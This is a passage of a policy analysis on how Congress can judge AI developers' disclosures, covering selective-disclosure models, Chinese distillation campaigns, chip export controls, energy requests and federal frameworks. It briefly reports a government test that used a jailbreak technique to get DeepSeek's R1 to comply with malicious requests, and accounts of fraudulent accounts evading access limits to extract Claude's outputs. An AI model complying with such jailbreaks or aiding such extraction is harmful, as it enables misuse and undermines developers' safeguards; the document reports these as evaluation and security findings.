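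If Larkfield has a result 90 percent of the time, the cutoff falls to about 0.24, and at 99 percent it is 0.09. The company therefore hides less as the aide becomes surer that a result exists. But when the company is silent, it is more likely to be hiding a result. It is doing so in 29 percent of silences in the first case and 68 percent in the second.

Larkfield hides reassuring results here because it wants a stronger response. A developer that wanted lighter rules would hide alarming results instead, meaning scores above 0.59 if it had a result half the time, or above 0.76 if it had one 90 percent of the time. An aide can therefore tell from the request which kind of result to ask about. Many developers make both kinds of request, so one company may have reason to withhold alarming results on one subject and reassuring results on another.

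This suggests that reporting laws should first establish whether a test took place. A law could name tests that every developer must run, or require companies to register a test before running it. Legislators would then know that a result existed and would suspect a company that withheld it, which would create much of the pressure to disclose. The state laws that require developers to assess catastrophic risks already do part of this. A duty to publish every result, without any duty to test, could give companies a reason not to test. New requirements can also change what firms disclose voluntarily, an effect that Dye (1986) tries to explain in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*.

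Real audiences are less suspicious than the ones in these models. If the aide kept her estimate at 0.5 whenever Larkfield was silent, Larkfield would hide half its results even if she knew it had them all. She may not even notice the silence, because she is dealing with several other subjects and no one has told her which tests to expect. Developers can also have good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic kept back the details of unpatched software flaws, for example, and their absence is no evidence that the finding is weak.

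### One alarm out of twenty tests

A result can be true and verifiable but still misleading if the company picked it from many. Suppose a company runs twenty independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 64 percent.

A chart of one alarming test would look the same to the aide whether Larkfield chose the test in advance or ran twenty tests and showed her one that raised an alarm. If Larkfield chose it in advance, and the test detects a real danger 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 16 and her belief that the model is dangerous should rise from 20 to 80 percent. If Larkfield picked the result from twenty such tests, the ratio is only about 1.6, because a dangerous model would almost certainly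 set off at least one of them and a harmless model usually would too. Her belief should then rise only to 28 percent.

If the aide knew that the other nineteen tests had come back negative, and all twenty measured the same danger, she would have strong evidence that the danger was absent, because a real danger should have produced about sixteen positive results rather than one.

Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest he showed. This fairly describes a half-hour briefing, but the assumption protects the buyer only if he knows how many observations there were. The aide's most useful question is therefore how many tests Larkfield ran, and the next is how it chose the ones on the slides. Larkfield could also set a stricter threshold for each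 test. If each test had a false-alarm rate of 0.25 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty tests would be just under 5 percent.

Selection also happens between companies. If five developers each run twenty such tests on harmless models, the chance that at least one of them has something alarming to report is over 99 percent. Congress will hear from that company, even if all five have acted honestly.

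The 64 percent figure holds only if the tests are independent, which they rarely are. Tests of one model often share tools, prompts and scoring software, so their errors tend to occur together. If the errors always coincided, the chance of a false alarm would be 5 percent no matter how many tests were run.

Many cyber findings are also demonstrations rather than statistical tests. If a model writes a working exploit, earlier failed attempts don't make it less real, but selective reporting distorts how often the model appears to succeed and at what cost. For example, the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos found in a $50 run was real, but the $50 excludes the cost of all the other runs.

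### Rival informants

An aide who distrusts Larkfield might call a company that would lose from Larkfield's bill. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. It finds that a sophisticated decisionmaker who knows the relevant variables and what each party wants may not need competition. A decisionmaker without that knowledge can't generally rely on competition, although it helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

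Suppose Larkfield has a 50 percent chance of learning the truth and shows proof only if the risk is real. If the aide hears nothing, her estimate of the chance that the risk is real should fall from 20 to 11 percent. Suppose a second fictional company, Corvane, has the same chance of learning the truth but shows proof only if the risk is not real. If neither company presents anything, her estimate should stay at 20 percent, because the two silences offset each other. But her chance of getting proof either way rises from 10 to 50 percent.

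This example simplifies a model from *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026). In the model, a group that is the only source on a subject is under more pressure to investigate, because the decisionmaker takes its silence as a sign that it is hiding something. Silence looks less suspicious when a rival is also silent, so groups that share a subject each have less reason to investigate.

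Frontier developers are often the only source of information about their own models. Corvane can't test a model that Larkfield hasn't released, so it can question Larkfield's interpretation but can't produce competing results. According to Lefebvre and Martimort's theory, Larkfield would be under strong pressure to investigate, but only if legislators paid attention to what it failed to report.

Rivals also often want the same thing. Suppose three developers give the aide the same warning, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If each decided independently to speak, the combined ratio would be about 3.4 and her belief should rise to 46 percent. If all three spoke because of one shared interest in the law, the second and third warnings would add nothing and her belief should stay at 27 percent. Competition is more useful when companies want opposite things, as Anthropic and Nvidia do on chip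 exports.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that partisans can be better investigators than a neutral party. Suppose a neutral analyst gains only when her work changes the decision. She has a 50 percent chance of finding evidence for Larkfield's law if she looks for it, and the same chance of finding evidence against it. If she looks on one side, she changes the decision half the time. If she looks on both, she still changes it only half the time, because the evidence sometimes cancels out, so she has no reason to do the extra work. Advocates for each side do have a reason to look for the evidence that supports them.

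This would work in Congress only if the advocates had comparable resources. A civil society group that opposes Larkfield's bill may be just as motivated, but it lacks the model, the logs and the computing power.

Rivals help less when nobody can verify their claims. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, extends Crawford and Sobel's model to several senders, who may each observe the risk with some error. The decisionmaker still can't learn the full truth, but she does well to consult senders with small and opposite biases. An aide can use this result when choosing which companies to call.

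### Statements that cost the speaker something

A company can make a claim more credible by giving something up. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) builds on earlier work showing that a sender can convey more by visibly spending money than by talk alone.

A delayed release can work in a similar way. Suppose holding its model back for two months would cost Larkfield $40 million but persuade Congress to pass a law worth $30 million to the company. If Larkfield knows that the risk isn't real, it won't delay, because it would lose $10 million overall. If the risk is real, an immediate release would also bring an expected $50 million in damages, so delaying is cheaper. The aide can then treat a delay as good evidence that the risk is real. But if the law were worth $60 million, Larkfield would delay either way, and she would learn nothing. To judge a delay, she has to compare the company's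 loss with what it expects to gain, and she will rarely know either figure. Companies also delay products for ordinary reasons, such as bugs or a shortage of computing power.

An admission that harms the speaker can be even stronger evidence. Suppose Larkfield tells the aide that its safeguards often fail, which could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. It might say this 30 percent of the time if it is true, but perhaps only 1 percent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 30, so if the aide had put the chance that the safeguards often fail at 20 percent, she should raise it to 88 percent. Courts use similar reasoning when they allow some secondhand testimony because the original speaker was acting against his own interest. If Larkfield doesn't mention its safeguards, the aide learns much less and should lower her estimate only to 15 percent.

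Whether a finding counts as an admission depends on what the discloser is requesting. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, the sender wants a stronger response, so, as Wolitzky notes, it could credibly "confess" that the risk is as low as possible. Anthropic's report that Mythos failed a simulation of industrial control systems is partly an admission of this kind, because it weakens the case for treating the model as a threat to power plants. But the report may also have reassured customers, so it wasn't purely against the company's interest.

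The statement "Our model is dangerously capable" is harder to classify. It sounds like an admission and may invite regulation, but it is also a claim to investors and customers that the product is powerful. If Larkfield would say this 30 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false, the ratio would be back at 1.5 and the aide's belief at 27 percent. Timing matters too, because a company gives up little by admitting something a newspaper is about to publish.

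Most of these models describe a single encounter, but lobbyists often return to the same lawmakers. *A Theory of Advocates* considers a planner who takes advice from the same biased source repeatedly and learns how accurate it is, which gives the source less reason to distort. This should restrain Larkfield if it expects to need the same committee next year. The restraint is weaker in Congress because aides change jobs and members lose their seats, and it is weakest for warnings of catastrophe. If Congress passes the law and no one attacks a water utility, the aide still won't know whether Larkfield was right.

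## Findings about Chinese developers, and requests on chips and electricity

When an American developer warns Congress about a Chinese rival, it usually also asks for something that would hold the rival back. The warning may be true, but it does the company little harm because it admits nothing about the company's own products. Some of these claims are easy to check because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so outsiders can repeat tests of how the models behave. But when a developer claims that a rival misused its service, most of the evidence is on the developer's own servers.

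### Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that alarmed Washington by coming close to the best American models. On June 25, Anthropic's Jack Clark testified about it to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the China committee. In September, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) gave members some of the numbers behind his testimony.

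Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan asked Clark how urgent the threat was, given that R1 answered questions about biological weapons while models like Claude "consistently refuse" them. Clark replied that Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization to R1-0528, a version released in May 2025. R1-0528 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

If the models refused at the same underlying rate, a gap that wide would arise by chance only 1 to 3 percent of the time, so DeepSeek's model seems more likely to help. But Claude refused only about half the questions, which is far from consistent, and Clark did not correct Stevens on this. He did volunteer that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". That statement is easier to believe because it weakened his own case for urgency.

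The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later ran its own test, using a common technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for US models, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

Clark asked Congress to authorize CAISI permanently, so that it could test foreign and American models, and to tighten chip export controls. His test results directly support more testing. They support chip controls only if DeepSeek's later models become capable enough to be dangerous, DeepSeek still leaves out safeguards, and a shortage of chips would slow it down. Access to chips affects how capable a model is, not whether it refuses a question, and R1 had more or less passed the capability part of the test.

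Clark relied on other evidence for the claim that chips hold DeepSeek back. DeepSeek reported training R1's underlying model on Nvidia H800 chips, which it had probably bought before the October 2023 controls covered them. It then delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had described the same failure two weeks earlier in a letter to the Commerce Department, citing the Financial Times, so the two accounts should probably count as one piece of evidence.

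Clark also cited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, but paraphrased him differently in two answers. In one, Clark said Chinese labs need up to four times as much computing power as American labs to reach the same capabilities. In the other, he said DeepSeek "operates at a 4x compute disadvantage". These claims differ, because a lab that needs four times as much computing power for the same result has inefficient methods or poor data, and could have that problem even with plenty of chips.

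His most specific request concerned the H20, a chip that the administration had recently licensed Nvidia to sell to China. Clark cited estimates that it ran trained models about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, and reports that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth in one quarter. He also backed a budget of $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls. His argument about chips is reasonable given those figures, but it does not depend on how R1 answered questions about biological weapons.

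### The disclosures of February 2026

In a memo sent to the China committee on February 12, 2026, titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation. According to the Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access limits through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically. OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American work (Taipei Times, 2026).

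Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, quoted more of the memo in his April testimony to the same committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). According to his testimony, OpenAI had also seen activity consistent with distillation from several other large Chinese developers and some university labs, and some attacks from Russia. The copying had also become more elaborate. Besides collecting answers to train on, the distillers used OpenAI's models to filter training data and to rate a model's answers in place of people.

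In the passage on remedies that Mahmood quotes, OpenAI recommends that government work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses". This request is modest and follows fairly directly from the finding, because a reader needs to accept only that companies defend themselves better when they coordinate and that government can help them coordinate.

A day after the memo, the Washington think tank FDD went further in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), presenting the allegations as proof that China relies on distillation to get around chip controls. FDD used them to ask for more support for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

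Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days after OpenAI's memo, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It recognized the campaigns because large numbers of coordinated accounts sent near-identical prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, such as coding and using software tools.

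Anthropic attributes each campaign to a named company "with high confidence". It relied on network addresses and technical details of the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their services. Anthropic therefore offers much more than a bare accusation, but it published none of the underlying records, so readers cannot check the matches.

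The number of exchanges differed greatly among the three companies. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The last column below uses his estimate and assumes that every exchange contained the same number of tokens.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of total | Estimated tokens |
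|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | 122 to 325 billion |

DeepSeek, the company that members of Congress know best, accounts for about 1 percent of the exchanges. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, quotes Lambert's estimate and claims that even divided among the three companies, the text would be "orders of magnitude" larger than the set of worked examples on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1. The research group Epoch AI puts that set at 6.4 billion tokens. An even split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much, but DeepSeek's actual share of the exchanges would give it less text than R1's set contained.

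The volume of data taken from Claude is an imperfect guide to its value for training, though. Mahmood thinks DeepSeek probably used only a few thousand samples in its original attacks. In some later requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which can help train a model without producing much text.

Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without protection. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns more cautiously that copying may reproduce abilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. The CAISI result is consistent with both claims. But a developer can leave out safeguards whether or not it distilled anything, so weak safeguards in a Chinese model don't show that distillation caused them.

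### What chip controls would change

Distillation requires another model's answers. A Chinese company distilling an American model gets them from the data centers that run that model, so limits on chip sales to China would not block its requests. Anthropic nonetheless argues in its February post that the distillation campaigns "reinforce the rationale for export controls", because collecting answers on this scale "requires access to advanced chips". *2028* says that Chinese labs need "a minimum threshold of compute" to distill effectively. Neither text gives a figure for the threshold.

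The claim is partly right. The new model has to be trained on the answers, and the computing power this takes rises roughly in line with the amount of text. Developers train frontier models on trillions of words. Everything the three companies took from Claude would amount to 5 to 13 percent of a training run on three trillion tokens, so a single pass over it would take fairly little computing power. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, takes much more because the model may try each task many times. Anthropic reports that distillers collect tens of thousands of tasks for this purpose, and their models would have to attempt those tasks on the distillers' own chips. Running the finished model for customers or an army also takes chips. Export controls would therefore limit how a Chinese developer can use the material far more than they limit its ability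 to collect it.

Scarce chips may also make distillation more attractive. CNAS notes that the method spares Chinese developers' limited computing power because American infrastructure generates the data. Anthropic lists distillation among the workarounds that Chinese labs use because of chip controls. Tighter controls would encourage copying if copied answers replace computing power, but would discourage it if a lab needs more computing power to make use of more answers. Both effects are plausible at different stages of training, and neither company has published evidence showing which is larger.

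Experience so far doesn't settle the question. In a later letter to lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and nearly twice the February total. Neither the existing controls nor the defenses Anthropic had described in February prevented it. Stricter controls might have left Alibaba less able to use what it collected, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure that.

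Distillation is more convincing as a reply to skeptics of chip export controls, who point to fast Chinese progress as a sign that the controls don't work. If Chinese developers copied much of that progress from American models, it is weaker evidence against the controls, as Anthropic also argues. The strength of this argument depends on how much they copied. Anthropic says the advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, but doesn't give a measurement.

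Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, gave a more cautious assessment in April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese developers, but that it was unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they keep up. She listed as other reasons their own innovation, cyber intrusions, theft by insiders and researchers who carry ideas from one employer to the next.

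The effect of distillation on Chinese models would be very hard to measure properly. As CNAS explains, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. They have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models do relatively well on coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles, which is what distillation would produce, but a company that put its money into coding would get the same result.

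Mahmood tries to get around the problem by pointing out that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones. He argues that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap. But published research, staff who change jobs and a shared supply of chips could all keep Chinese models a steady distance behind. The gap may also have been less steady than he suggests, since Clark told the China committee that R1 had narrowed the American lead from 18 months to 6.

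### Anthropic's plan for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, combines the chip and distillation arguments. It describes two futures. In one, the US closes the gaps in its controls and has a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the other, it doesn't, and Chinese models are nearly level with American ones. Anthropic asks policymakers to act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centers and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also asks them to deter distillation, perhaps by making clear that it is illegal, and to promote exports of American AI.

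The evidence on smuggling and data centers supports tighter chip controls better than the distillation figures do. Much of it comes from outside the company, and a legislator could accept it and vote for tighter controls without believing the distillation claims. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which the controls don't prevent because they cover the sale of chips but not remote use. The House Select Committee on the CCP also found that China gets around the controls through the cloud and lawfully buys large volumes of advanced chips.

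The forecast of a 12 to 24 month lead has much weaker support. Anthropic cites an outside estimate that stricter controls would leave the US with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but it doesn't explain how it gets from that ratio to a lead in months. It also quotes Chinese executives who call chip shortages their main constraint. When Chinese officials call the controls futile, Anthropic dismisses this as probably an attempt to influence Washington. But the executives have interests too, since a company that wants to buy Nvidia chips again has some reason to stress how badly it needs them.

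Anthropic also uses findings about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built a similar model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sees some validity in this argument because China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might apply. But in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites research that found it unclear whom those rules cover and whether the ministry could handle the reports.

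### Who else has confirmed the campaigns

Google published findings on the same day as OpenAI's memo. According to CNAS, Google documented a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to extract a model's reasoning, but did not say who was behind it. Google also competes with Chinese developers, but it had little to gain from findings that did not accuse them.

Several official statements that seem to corroborate the companies' claims depend partly on the companies themselves. The China committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. CyberScoop reported that the committee had met with US industry leaders and quoted an unnamed OpenAI executive. When Mahmood cited the committee's conclusion a year later to support OpenAI's allegations, he was therefore to some extent citing OpenAI. Just Security similarly relies on the February disclosures when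 it says it is "now clear" that engineering alone doesn't explain China's efficiency gains.

Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about distillation on their platforms, according to ASIS International. On April 22, 2026, the committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter distillation campaigns. The next day, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, issued the memo on China's industrial-scale copying that both companies discussed with House Homeland Security staff. Anthropic then cited the vote and the memo in *2028* as signs that policymakers had recognized the threat. Both show that officials believed the companies, but not what the officials had checked.

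The best official support came in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six China-based companies of large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These agencies can collect their own intelligence, but they may also have relied on the developers' records.

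People in China have made similar claims. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". It also reports that a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation was widespread. R1's base model often introduced itself as ChatGPT, which fits the accusation, although it could have learned this from the many ChatGPT answers on the open web. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo.

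All this evidence makes it very likely that Chinese developers distill American models on a large scale, but it gives much less support to the claim that they would fall far behind without distillation.

### Objections from chip sellers, open-model researchers and China scholars

Nvidia loses sales when the US tightens chip controls. The argument that favors Nvidia is that customers who build on American chips will keep using American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, put this as "Winning the AI race = market share", according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), which argues against him. Ding adds that controls may speed up the growth of China's own chip industry and shift supply chains in ways that weaken later controls.

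Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That is a strong answer for the next few years, but Ding's objection is about a longer period. He studied more than ten earlier technologies with broad uses and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. The two sides disagree about chips largely because they disagree about how soon AI will matter. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chips, and the controls will have achieved less. Even a temporary delay could be decisive if it takes two years, as Anthropic expects.

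Open-model researchers worry more about the request to outlaw distillation. Toner explains that companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics distill commercial models for research. The Allen Institute used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Fortune asked where ordinary industry practice begins, and Ding credits Lambert with showing that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI developers. Toner notes that the companies currently treat the campaigns as breaches of their terms of service. If Congress outlawed all such breaches, the law could expose an American startup or a university lab to liability as well as DeepSeek. CNAS avoids much of this problem by defining adversarial distillation as unauthorized extraction for the benefit of a foreign adversary, and H.R. 8283 likewise focuses on "entities of concern".

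A post on the blog Interconnected argues that some Chinese labs distill because they lack good training data, and that large technology companies have much less need to distill than independent labs do. A lab short of data would have a reason to distill even if it had plenty of chips, so chip controls would not remove that reason. Part of the post's evidence was that Anthropic had not publicly accused any of the large companies. The letter about Alibaba, if accurate, weakens that evidence.

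Toner warns against concentrating on distillation. It yields only training material, while a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model. Stricter monitoring would also block some legitimate customers. She recommends measures that would help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers. She adds that concern for trade secrets should not become a reason to withhold test results from government. The companies want help protecting their technology, so a legislator could reasonably ask for more disclosure in return.

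### Electricity

Developers can't discover a power shortage by testing a model, so they need a different justification for requesting electricity. OpenAI has mostly used competition with China. In its March 2025 submission to the White House science office, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It soon made a similar case to a House working group on AI and energy. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025), the company's letter answered a request for its views from Representative Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota and discussed American energy dominance, a secure grid and outpacing China.

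In another submission to the science office, on October 27, OpenAI (2025) called electricity a "strategic asset" that underpins the country's lead in AI. A month later, Chan Park, who runs the company's US policy work, backed the SPEED Act in *Support for H.R. 4776* (Park, 2025). The bill is meant to make federal permitting faster and more uniform. Park opened the statement by describing how AI helps people.

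Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the October submission in a letter to OpenAI and worried that the company was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees". She asked when it would seek or accept government financial support. OpenAI would gain from cheap and plentiful power whether or not China was catching up, so its appeal to national competition gives legislators little evidence of how much power the country needs.

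The argument about chips also makes the competition argument for electricity look less urgent. Anthropic counts abundant, cheap energy among China's strengths, but argues that Chinese labs can't compete because they lack chips. If it is right, the US already has a large advantage in computing power, and faster permits would mainly extend it. They might still be worth having, since chips are useless without power. *2028* makes no requests about electricity, although Anthropic's *Policy* page asks for faster permits.

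OpenAI came closer to attaching a hazard finding to an energy request in May 2026. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress asking them to address a shortage of "strategic compute", meaning a dedicated government supply of chips, data centers, energy infrastructure and technical staff (Lehane, 2026). He compared this supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He wrote that OpenAI had seen "a sharp jump" from one model generation to the next in models' ability to threaten critical infrastructure and to help defend it. He argued that government defenders would need the best models and secure computers to run them on, and that computers take longer to build than models take to improve.

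That is a sensible argument for giving government defenders more computing power, and Lehane pointed to a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. But he gave no test result for the jump. His cybersecurity references lead to the page for Daybreak, OpenAI's security program. His example of success was a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that ran OpenAI's o3 model, so the company presumably expects some of the new capacity to run its products too. The finding also doesn't support faster permits for commercial data centers. If each generation of models is much more dangerous than the last, a legislator might just as reasonably conclude that developers should build the next one more slowly.

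### Chip legislation in December 2026

Supporters of chip controls have tried to pass them through the annual defense bill before. In September 2025, the Senate's version contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips abroad. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, urged senators to remove it, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

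At a House Foreign Affairs hearing in January 2026, witnesses and lawmakers criticized the administration's December 2025 approval of Nvidia H200 chip sales to China. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, while the White House's top technology adviser defended them (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). In June, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic's models, a different kind of control from what the company had requested.

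This year's unfinished defense bill is the quickest remaining way to enact the limits Anthropic wants. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to it, but the White House has resisted such limits before. H.R. 8283 and the separate chip bills in Anthropic's lobbying report have only until January to become law.

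## Findings about their own models, and requests on state law and liability

When a developer reports a danger in its own model, any law it proposes in response would also govern the developer. Such requests are harder to judge than a warning about a Chinese rival, because a company may sincerely want strict rules and also know that it can meet them more cheaply than its competitors can. One way to judge a request is to ask whether a legislator who believed the finding, but didn't know which company had reported it, would ask for the same thing.

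OpenAI and Anthropic each submitted a detailed proposal to Congress in June 2026 and made further proposals in the autumn. Both accepted new duties for themselves and wanted Congress to displace at least some state law.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework* on June 2. In the opening, the company says it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems", meaning that AI is already speeding up AI development. It adds that models are beginning to show abilities that raise concerns about cyberattacks and biological misuse. The opening gives no test results for either claim.

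OpenAI then asks for what it calls reverse federalism. Congress would write into federal law the rules that California, New York and Illinois had worked out for frontier developers, and bar the states from regulating the same risks. CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. Developers would also assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor every year.

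OpenAI presents the three state laws as a consensus, which overstates their agreement on audits. Only the Illinois law requires them, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out. OpenAI therefore accepted a duty that two of its three model states had not imposed. The other requirements would be less demanding for OpenAI. CSIS found that state bills mirroring existing industry practice became law, while stricter ones failed.

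In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined clause by clause what Congress would need to make the blueprint work. Khan found that the blueprint specifies preemption in far more detail than measurement. Preemption can take effect as soon as a bill becomes law, but there is no agreed test for recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The blueprint leaves CAISI to develop one later with the companies it would measure. It also doesn't define "severe risk", which triggers several of the duties. Khan expects similar trouble with "critical safety incident", because the government still hasn't settled which incidents companies must report under a 2022 law on cyberattacks.

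If Congress passed everything at once, it could preempt California's law, which is already in force with its own penalties, before the federal replacement worked. That gap looks worse in light of OpenAI's disclosure. If AI really is speeding up its own development, the country most urgently needs a way to measure the speed, and a few years without working rules would be especially risky. Legislators who believe OpenAI's disclosure could therefore pass the measurement provisions first and delay preemption until CAISI has usable methods.

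The mandatory evaluation is also weaker than it sounds. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up. If CAISI could finish four evaluations in a quarter and developers submitted ten models, six could legally be released without evaluation. The annual audit would check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified.

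The blueprint covers only catastrophic risks. It leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, which drive most AI regulation and regularly cost companies with many customers money. Khan calls this narrow focus both defensible and convenient. It matches the finding, which concerns only catastrophic risk. But the preemption then has to be just as narrow, and the blueprint defines its scope only as "the same frontier safety risks". Khan expects years of litigation over that phrase unless Congress defines it.

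The best argument for a national law is that these dangers cross state lines, so one state's rules can't fully protect its residents. That is a reason to set a national minimum, but not to bar states from requiring more. The usual reason for barring them is the cost of complying with many different laws, and that cost would be the same even if the models were harmless.

### Anthropic's framework

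Eight days later, Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that used the Mythos finding to argue for binding rules. Anthropic (2026) wanted government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous models, a power that OpenAI's blueprint had left out.

Under the framework, an agency could act if the developer failed to publish the required reports or complete the evaluation. It could also act if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the result, or lacked the time or access to do the job properly, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

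Anthropic then offers several possible limits on the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court, forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, or both. The agency would be powerful if the law included every remedy and no limits, but it might rarely act if the law included every limit. In June, a legislator could not tell which version of the law Anthropic would prefer.

The framework is more specific about evaluators, who would have no financial interest in the developer, would see its unredacted risk report and most capable models, and could publish their disagreements with it. Anthropic warns about "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the evaluator that demands the least, and suggests that government rate evaluators and perhaps assign them at random. Under random assignment, Anthropic would lose control over who examines it, which is some reason to take the suggestion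 seriously.

Anthropic argued that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal law "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it said, the federal law should displace state law only for the functions it expressly takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk.

The finding supports most of this. Rapid growth in capability is a reason for rules that officials can update, and the framework has the agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. The framework also acknowledges that dangerous models may later need less computing power, so Congress might need a threshold based on what a model can do. The finding gives less support to the size test, because a small company's model is exempt from every duty, however dangerous it is, until the company reaches the framework's threshold for revenue or research spending. Anthropic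 can answer that the test spares startups, which also weakens the suspicion that it wants rules to keep new competitors out.

### The FRONTIER Act

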